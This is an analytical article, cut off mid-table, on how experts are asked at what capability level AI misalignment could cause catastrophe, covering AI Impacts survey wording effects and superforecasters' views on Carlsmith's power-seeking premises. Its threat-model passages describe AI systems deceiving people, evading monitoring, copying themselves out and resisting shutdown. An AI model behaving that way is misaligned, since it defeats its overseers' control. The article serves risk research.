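# Asking experts how capable AI must be before misalignment could cause a catastrophe

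## What a capability threshold is and how experts are asked about it

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which people judge a given harm feasible, or likely enough to require action. AI companies write such thresholds into their safety policies, and governments have encouraged this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that 16 companies promised at that year's AI summit in Seoul to define when severe risks from a model would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. Some thresholds concern misuse, such as help with making biological weapons, while others concern misalignment, an AI system's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend.

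The misalignment scenario that researchers discuss most is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that such a system would have to carry out long plans on its own, deceive people, recognise when someone is testing it, evade monitoring and keep running despite attempts to shut it down. They add that experts do not agree on what combination or level of these abilities loss of control would require.

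No misaligned system has yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers cannot estimate the capability threshold from past cases. They instead use expert elicitation, which means collecting judgements from chosen people by a set procedure, usually as probabilities or ratings. Few studies ask directly how capable AI must be before misalignment could cause a catastrophe. Most ask related questions, and the differences between the questions matter when comparing results.

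Definitions of "catastrophe" also vary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the word for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. The AI developer Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses it only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An expert with several million deaths in mind may well name a lower capability level than one thinking of human extinction.

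### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Studies of AI risk put at least four different questions to experts:

- When will AI reach a given level of capability?
- What level of capability does a given catastrophe scenario need?
- How likely is a catastrophe if AI reaches a given level?
- Has a model that exists today reached the level?

Experts answer the question about timing with a date, the question about what a scenario requires with a description of abilities, and the question about likelihood with a conditional forecast, which is a probability that assumes something else has happened. Judging whether a current model has reached a level depends on test results and experience with that model.

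Many well-known forecasts combine when AI will reach a given capability level with how likely a catastrophe is if it does. Suppose two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, and both think one could happen only if AI reaches some very high capability level. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that AI reaches that level by then, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The second puts those chances at 10% and 50%. Their unconditional forecasts are both 5%, so they don't show that the second person thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely if AI reaches that level.

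What capabilities a scenario requires is also a separate question from how likely the scenario is. An expert may hold that loss of control requires, at a minimum, a system able to copy itself to outside servers and stay hidden there, and still put the chance of catastrophe from such a system at one in ten thousand. Whether a present model has crossed a given threshold is an even more distant question. Under the policy that Anthropic had in force in early February 2026, once a model crossed a threshold named AI R&D-4, the company had to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had mitigated them. An employee can have a firm view on whether a model has crossed that threshold without having any view on whether the threshold is in the right place.

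### What "feasible" can mean

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires several steps in any elicitation, including defining the question well. The question "At what level does catastrophe become feasible?" falls short of that standard in several ways.

It leaves open whether "feasible" means possible or likely. Anthropic's threshold for misalignment covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The systems meet the threshold when it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic does not define "plausible" numerically. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting thresholds seemed to focus mostly on whether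 a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less on how likely the harm was. They warn that this can set thresholds too low, because other things may prevent the harm. For instance, attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences.

A capability level can also be necessary for a catastrophe without being sufficient. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its "critical capability levels" as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable because the model should lack what the harm requires. Reaching a level does not establish how likely harm is. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control also requires that the system have a propensity to use its abilities against human control and that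 people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A model far above the threshold could do no harm if it lacked that propensity or had no access to anything important.

An expert's answer also depends on which safeguards they assume. A survey respondent who tacitly assumes that monitoring works will give a lower probability than one who assumes there is no monitoring. Risk managers in other industries distinguish inherent risk, the level before mitigations, from residual risk, the level that remains after them. Google sets its capability levels "absent mitigation measures", so they concern inherent risk, and it assesses residual risk separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers also tend to measure marginal risk, the difference from a chosen baseline, and that they choose different baselines. The distinction between inherent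 and residual risk is harder to maintain for misalignment than for misuse, because the ability to evade monitoring is one of the capabilities in question, and a safeguard that works at one capability level may therefore fail at the next.

The threshold also depends on how many systems are involved. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Many copies would work together to replace a whole research staff. Chin likewise separates risks from a single AI agent from risks that arise when many agents interact and no single agent is the cause. A respondent who pictures one rogue program will probably set a much higher capability threshold than one who pictures a hundred thousand copies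 working inside a company.

### The threshold as a formula

Much of this becomes clearer with the threshold in symbols. Let c stand for a level of capability, with the levels in ascending order, and let t be a tolerance, the highest probability of catastrophe that someone is willing to accept. The threshold is the lowest level at which the probability reaches the tolerance:

threshold(t) = min { c : P(catastrophe | c) ≥ t }

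Koessler and colleagues recommend much the same procedure, described in words. A company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, models how capabilities could lead to harm, and looks for the capabilities at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit.

To estimate P(catastrophe | c), an expert needs a time period, a definition of catastrophe and an assumption about safeguards. The probability also depends on how AI reaches level c, since a world that gets there in two years has less time to prepare than one that takes thirty. Two experts who make different assumptions about these things are estimating different curves.

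In an invented example, the blanks are the same for respondents A and B, and only their probabilities differ. Each respondent gives the chance of catastrophe at four levels of capability.

| Level | A's probability | B's probability | Rise from the level below (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 3 | 5% | 0.5% | 5 times |
| 4 | 20% | 2% | 4 times |

A and B agree exactly on the relative increase in risk from each level to the next. At a tolerance of 1%, however, A's threshold is level 2 and B's is level 4, because B's probability at level 3 is only 0.5%. At a tolerance of 5%, A names level 3 and B names none of the four levels. In a pilot study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, groups likewise agreed on relative risk but disagreed on absolute risk.

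People who agree on the probabilities can still name different thresholds if they tolerate different amounts of risk. If two people both accept A's curve, one who tolerates 0.1% will name level 1 and one who tolerates 10% will name level 4. People can also name the same threshold while disagreeing about the probabilities. If A tolerates 10% and B tolerates 1%, both name level 4, even though A thinks a catastrophe at that level is ten times as likely as B does. We can therefore infer little from an answer of "level 4" alone about what the respondent expects to happen. When levels are coarse, small revisions can also have large effects. If A lowers the estimate for level 2 from 1% to 0.9%, the threshold at a tolerance of 1% moves up to level 3.

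Other industries publish risk tolerances with a unit of exposure. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A tolerance of "a 1% chance of catastrophe" from AI also needs to specify whether it applies per year, per model, or to all systems at that capability level for as long as they exist.

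Choosing t also means weighing harms against benefits and the cost of mitigation. A machine-learning researcher has no special authority on that, so Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set t. They advise companies to use a tolerance to help set capability thresholds, and then to act mainly on those thresholds. They do not propose relying on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are still unreliable and a fixed limit gives a company a reason to produce low ones.

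One way to keep the two parts separate is to ask experts only for the curve and have someone else set the tolerance. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for cyberattacks. They take a benchmark, rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask the expert to suppose that it is the hardest one an AI model can solve, meaning the model succeeds at it more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware. Interpolating between the answers gives risk as a function of capability.

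Murray and colleagues intend the method for loss of control as well, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks, where a human attacker supplies the bad intent. A misalignment version would have to account for the model's own propensities, which a ranking of tasks by difficulty doesn't measure. Building a single risk model can also take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur.

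### How researchers collect the answers

The cheapest format is the survey, in which many people answer the same written questions once, without talking to each other. Researchers can randomly split the sample in half, word a question differently for each half, and measure the framing effect, a change in answers caused only by the wording or format. They usually cannot find out how a respondent interpreted a question.

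In a Delphi study, anonymous panellists answer questions, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction as the method's core principles. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the format with 272 experts. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates and then revise them, and the researchers combine the revised figures. For each quantity, every expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the truth lies between the bounds.

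A semi-structured interview follows a prepared list of topics but lets the interviewer pursue whatever comes up. It is the best format for finding cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a person's estimate, but it is poor for counting how many people hold a view. A workshop brings experts together to produce something jointly, often a list of thresholds or red lines (capabilities or behaviours that they treat as unacceptable whatever the safeguards). Participants in a forecasting panel assign probabilities to precisely worded events, usually give written reasons, and are sometimes paid for accuracy.

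The people asked are mostly machine-learning researchers, specialists in AI safety or governance, employees of AI companies, and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Each group has an obvious weakness. Many safety specialists chose their work because they already thought the risk was high. Company employees know the models best but have a stake in the answer. Superforecasters haven't shown that their skill extends to questions like this. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* favours people with substantive knowledge of the quantity over people with training in probability and statistics. Murray and colleagues try to combine both kinds of expertise by taking estimates from domain experts and having superforecasters probe the reasoning during the discussion.

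Studies in this field generally report medians, because answers about catastrophe span several orders of magnitude and a few very high ones can dominate an average. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is above 11%. Raising the top answer to 90% would not change the median. However, a median can hide disagreement. If half a panel answers 0.1% and the other half 20%, the median is about 10%, which no one on the panel gave as an answer.

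### What other fields have learned about expert judgement

Volcanologists, nuclear engineers and public health agencies have used formal elicitation for decades, and some of them have checked the results. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the most thoroughly tested procedure, the "classical model" that Roger Cooke and others developed in the 1980s. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the analysts know the answers or will soon learn them. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The outer two enclose a 90% range, so over ten questions about one true value should fall outside. If the expert's ranges are sound, the chance of three or more misses is 7%, and of five or more, 0.2%. The analysts use this probability as a score for accuracy, multiply it by a score for how narrow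 and therefore informative the ranges are, and give more weight to experts who score higher.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies with 516 experts, of whom only 133 passed a conventional statistical test of accuracy at the 5% level. Within a single panel, the best and worst accuracy scores generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Luck does not seem to explain the differences. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers within each panel, the real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies. Chance alone would produce that result in two or three.

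So it matters how researchers combine the answers. In 42 of the 49 studies, weighting experts by performance gave a better overall score on held-out calibration questions than weighting them equally. The method's own developers reported these results. The equally weighted combinations were slightly more accurate statistically (an average score of 0.54 against 0.43) but scored lower overall because their ranges were wider. A more practical finding for AI surveys is that pooling experts' full ranges with equal weights and taking the median of the pool reduced prediction error by 29% compared with averaging their medians. With performance weights, the reduction was 58%. Cooke and colleagues could make this comparison because every expert had given a range. A survey that collects only one number per person cannot pool answers this way.

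*Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of threats to bays in New Zealand, compared experts' estimates before and after a workshop and found evidence that meeting as a group widened their ranges and reduced overconfidence. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* records long-standing complaints against Delphi studies, including that results are sensitive to ambiguous questions and that the procedure pushes people towards consensus. It also gives Cooke's reply that many such faults come from using the method badly. The health care review found a lack of empirical support for recommendations on almost all detailed choices of method.

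It is doubtful how far any of this applies to misalignment. Colson and Cooke hold that elicitation suits quantities that could be measured in principle but not in practice, such as the toxicity in humans of a new substance for which there are related measurements in other organisms. They say it does not suit subjects that lack relevant scientific expertise and measurements, and they cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on behaviour. A threshold for catastrophe has features of both kinds. Experiments on deception, evasion of monitoring and self-copying give experts some evidence, but the outcome depends on what companies, governments and the AI systems themselves do. Calibration questions are also a problem, because researchers can score experts on AI events that resolve within a year or two, such as benchmark results, but nobody has shown that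 people who forecast those well are also better at judging the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

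## How question wording changes answers in the AI Impacts surveys

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks published AI researchers when machines will match human abilities and how good or bad the consequences will be. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question asks about extremely bad outcomes assuming AI reaches a stated level. This comes close to asking how capable AI must be before a catastrophe becomes feasible, which the survey doesn't ask. The survey also gives different versions of many questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents, so it provides unusually good evidence on how much wording matters.

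*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the first wave, which had 352 respondents. The second wave had 738, and the 2023 wave had 2,778. AI Impacts titled its latest results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle describing the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The comparisons below come mostly from the 2023 wave. Its forecasts are out of date, but they still show how the same population answers differently worded questions.

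For that wave, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published the year before in one of six leading AI venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders, and 15% of the people it contacted answered at least one question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, most questions went to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents, so a question may have few answers because few people saw it. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

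### Two descriptions of nearly the same level

The survey defines human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour occurs when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is inherently an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

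Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report very different dates for the two:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

To get these dates, the researchers asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability and fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them. They then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(y) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone arriving by year y, the group's forecast is

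F(y) = (F₁(y) + … + Fₙ(y)) / n

and the 50% date is the year in which F reaches one half. This is the equal-weight pooling of whole distributions that did better than averaging medians in Cooke and colleagues' comparison.

The forecasts put full automation 69 years after HLMI, which is the wrong order if an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task could then do every occupation, so full automation could not come after HLMI, and it might come earlier if some tasks belong to no occupation. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022. It is very unlikely to come from a difference in who answered, because the two groups were random parts of one sample, with 1,714 people asked about HLMI and 774 about full automation. The 10% dates are only ten years apart, which suggests that the wording about occupations mainly led people to allow for a very long delay.

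Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list several candidates. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The people asked about full automation had also first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

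Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording excludes deployment. If specialists writing about the survey misread the question this way, some of the people who answered it in a few minutes presumably did too.

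The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that the contrast makes no sense and that readers should mostly disregard the 2116 date, except to compare it with answers to similar wording in other years. He thinks researchers were probably reasoning far more clearly about HLMI. He may be right, but the survey gives no direct evidence for this. The people asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, and it is normally good practice to have experts think through specific cases before they give a number. At least one of the two dates misrepresents what researchers would say on reflection, but the data don't show which.

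### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

A second difference in format affected every question about timing. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, such as the number of years until they would give HLMI a 50% chance. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. Counting from 2023, the first group's answers put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057.

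Answers in both formats are points on the same probability curve, so a person with a settled view would give matching answers. Most people probably have no such curve in mind and construct an answer when asked. Someone may say "twenty years" when asked when the chance will reach 50%, yet hesitate to go above 30% when asked for the chance within twenty years. Asking about fixed years produced later forecasts in the earlier surveys too. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally, and the headline date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

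The 17-year gap between question formats is larger than the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, which attracted far more attention. The fall still reflects a change in opinion, because both surveys used both formats in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Repeated surveys with identical questions can show that researchers have changed their minds even when the wording makes any single date unreliable.

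### Four questions about extinction

The survey has two types of question about catastrophe, and nearly every respondent answered one of each. The first type begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The second type of question has three versions, and each respondent saw only one. All three begin "What probability do you put on", name a cause, and ask about it leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half of the respondents saw the general version, and about a quarter saw each of the others. The 2023 results were as follows.

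| Cause or assumption in the question | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% |
| HLMI exists at some point ("extremely bad" outcome) | "in the long run" | 5% | 9% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

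The version that names human inability to control AI is the closest to loss of control as defined earlier, and it received the highest estimates. Its estimates should have been no higher than the general version's, because any extinction caused by people's inability to control AI systems is also caused by AI advances. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions, but random assignment makes the groups comparable. A likely explanation is an effect that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented in the 1980s, in which people judge a specific story more probable than the broader category that contains it. The phrase "inability to control" gives respondents a specific way for the disaster to happen, which "future AI advances" does not. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control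 AI, which would justify a higher number.

Adding a time limit of 100 years had little effect. The median stayed the same and the mean was slightly lower, which is consistent because the risk within 100 years can't exceed the risk over all time. Respondents may have expected almost all the danger to come within that period, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

The answers that assume HLMI are harder to reconcile with the rest. "Extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, so it should receive at least as much probability. Assuming that HLMI exists should also raise the risk, if it changes it at all, for anyone who thinks that more capable AI is more dangerous. Yet the mean is only 9%, against 16.2% for the general version. The probabilities are connected by

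P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe | HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe | no HLMI)

A respondent whose answers match the two means and who gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing would attribute 7.2 percentage points of risk (0.8 × 9%) to worlds where HLMI arrives. The remaining 9 points would require a 45% chance of catastrophe in worlds where it never does. Hardly any respondents can have meant that, so the response format is a more plausible cause. People who must divide 100% among five outcomes give some of it to each of the four besides catastrophe, whereas a question about extinction alone gives them no other outcomes to weigh against it.

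Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) found a far larger difference in another experiment on format. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to a different prompt. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their median of 5% would mean very little.

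Grace doubts that they would. People who think the chance is one in a million but feel they should enter a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that she knows of no replication of the result, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the others. Her first point is a good response to the claim that people round tiny numbers up. It is a weaker response to the possibility that people have no stable number and take their sense of scale from the examples and the answer box. AI Impacts has not reported asking its own questions in the "1 in X" form.

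### What this means for HLMI as a threshold

The question about long-run impact comes closest to the curve P(catastrophe | c) from the previous section, with HLMI as the level c, but it doesn't measure the risk at that level. Respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and then judge everything that follows, including systems far more capable than HLMI. A person could answer 20% because they fear what AI will become decades later, while thinking that a system that barely counts as HLMI would be fairly safe. Most respondents evidently did not expect HLMI to bring immediate, dramatic change. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty.

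The assumption that HLMI will exist also excludes some of the worst cases, because HLMI would never exist if AI destroyed humanity before machines could do every task. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results similarly argued that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed either HLMI or full automation, and that forecasts of the two are therefore little help in judging how close such an AI is.

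The definition of HLMI partly supports this complaint. It requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including the tasks machines are worst at. In 2023, respondents expected it to take 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home, but far less time before it could download and fine-tune a language model by itself. A system that is excellent at deception, hacking and AI research but cannot wire a house falls short of HLMI. Nobody has shown that wiring houses matters to a takeover, although someone who thinks an AI would need to run factories and power stations without human help might reasonably include physical work in the threshold. The cost requirement also fits poorly, since a system that costs more than the workers it could replace may still be dangerous. The definition doesn't mention plans or goals either, whereas Joe Carlsmith's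 definition of an APS system requires agentic planning and strategic awareness.

In the survey's questions about single tasks, "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore count as feasible before any existing model can do it. A safety policy that took effect as soon as a dangerous task became feasible would apply before the dangerous system existed, which may be desirable, but tests of current models couldn't detect when to apply it.

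A regulator who wanted to know how soon a threshold set at HLMI would matter could have taken 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey. The 10% dates were arguably more useful for planning, because they were closer together and a regulator has to be ready before the 50% date. The harder problem is that these dates are only about timing and don't show that HLMI is the right place for the threshold.

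### Whether the questions and the sample favour alarm

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 wave. He told *Scientific American* in January 2024 that many of the questions came from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Some questions asked respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

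The objection about assuming HLMI applies only to the question about long-run impact, since the three versions of the extinction question do not assume it. Even a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can say what it would do if it existed, and can put 0% on "extremely bad". But others can easily misreport "a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes if HLMI exists" as "a 5% chance of extinction". Dietterich worries more broadly that repeatedly asking about extinction in a survey makes it seem more likely. According to Grace, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up even as an example, and the separate question about extinction came at the end. She also points out that respondents were asked about the subject in several ways and that all the medians were 5% or 10%.

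That agreement between the medians is weaker evidence than it looks. Five per cent is a round number that many people choose for "unlikely but not negligible", and when the median falls within a large group of identical answers, it will stay the same even if wording or opinion changes considerably. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the forecast dates for HLMI changed a great deal. The means respond to changes across the whole range of answers, and the highest mean among the four questions is twice the lowest.

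Grace has better evidence on response bias. About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so safety specialists were roughly a tenth of respondents at most. Among those who had thought about these effects only "a little" or "very little", the median for the extinction questions was the same 5%. The groups with the lowest response rates also did not all lean toward the same view. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher.

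None of this covers people who, like Dietterich, refuse because they object to the survey. Grace knows of a few, and she cites a tiny informal poll which suggested that they could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. Since 85% of those invited did not answer, objectors would then be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts collected. Grace reports that the answer at that percentile is still 5%, so the median would not change, though the mean would fall somewhat. If objectors made up a third of non-respondents, the median could well be lower.

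Grace does not present the numbers as reliable forecasts. She writes that individual answers vary so much that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. She thinks the numbers are mainly useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The difference between 5% and 10% hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters a great deal for setting a capability threshold.

### Which catastrophe respondents have in mind

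Grace also acknowledges that it isn't clear what respondents imagine when they answer. The survey combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents mentioned quite different disasters in their written comments. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey that addressed this directly. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, a much more specialised group than the AI Impacts respondents, and received 75 responses. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had caused it.

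The scenarios imply very different levels of capability without specifying them. In one, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. It would have to outmatch every human institution, and probably every other AI system, in strategy and technology. Two more come from a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the first, many AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want, and humanity gradually loses its influence over the future. These systems need to be good at their jobs and widely used, but they do not need to deceive anyone or plan a takeover. In the second, influence-seeking systems behave well while weak and turn on people once established throughout the economy. They must understand their situation and hide their aims, but none has to be strong enough to win alone.

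The other two named scenarios were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by developments in AI. Neither requires misalignment. For example, an AI system that could reliably locate nuclear submarines might make a war more likely even if it could not act on its own.

Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and no scenario stood out as the one the field expected. Most had little confidence in their own estimates, and they left a substantial share of the probability for scenarios not on the list. If specialists are this divided about how a catastrophe would happen, a single figure for "extinction or similar" combines answers about events with quite different requirements. A researcher who mainly fears a gradual loss of influence may place the dangerous level of capability well below HLMI, while one who fears a single dominant system may place it far above.

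Clarke and colleagues did not ask about capability levels. Respondents gave the probability of each scenario on the assumption that a catastrophe had happened, so the results don't show how likely a catastrophe is or how capable the AI systems in each scenario would have to be.

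## Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, first described what an AI system would have to be able to do to be dangerous, then estimated the chance that such systems cause a catastrophe. He split the case for concern into six premises and gave each a probability. Other people, including 21 superforecasters, later gave the premises their own probabilities. Their answers show separately how likely they thought AI was to reach the dangerous level and how likely they thought a catastrophe was if it did.

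### What an APS system is

"APS" stands for advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. As a rough guide, the system could predict the consequences of resisting a shutdown about as accurately as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans.

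The argument needs all three properties because it assumes that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well would have a reason to seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. That reason doesn't apply to a system that doesn't plan, however capable it is. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it chooses its output to promote some objective. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does plan, but its model covers only the Go board, so none of its plans could involve getting more computers. People can presumably stop a system that plans and understands power but is bad at everything that would help it gain power.

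Carlsmith deliberately set the capability level low. An APS system may consist of many smaller systems working together, and it doesn't have to match people at everything, so a system that cannot wire a house could qualify. He says that if he had to choose a more precise threshold, it would be close to HLMI, but he doesn't think the danger requires that much capability. He leaned towards conditions that are necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and he doubts that any good capability threshold is both. His conditions are only approximately necessary, since he accepts that less capable systems might also seek power.

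### The six premises

The premises all concern what happens by 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
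5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

Each probability after the first is a conditional forecast that assumes all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them are true:

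P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

Carlsmith estimated about 5%. He warned that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also warned that putting low or high figures into the formula gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Good Judgment's project

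The forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the review, recommending a contract of $231,000. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, before the exchange collapsed.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters gave their probabilities and wrote reviews without consulting each other. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. According to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's index of the responses to his report, they completed almost the same survey as the academics and researchers who had already reviewed it. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team and challenge each other's views, and more superforecasters joined.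 In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a final update, then took the median of everyone's last forecast on each question.

The procedure resembles a Delphi study, but it can't show how much the discussion changed people's minds, because the group also grew between the rounds and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. For example, the median for disempowerment (premise 5) fell from 13.5% to 5%, and the discussion, the new members and the new models could each have contributed.

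### Where the two sides disagreed

The table shows Carlsmith's original figures beside the superforecasters' final medians. The "so far" columns multiply each figure by all those above it.

| Premise | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
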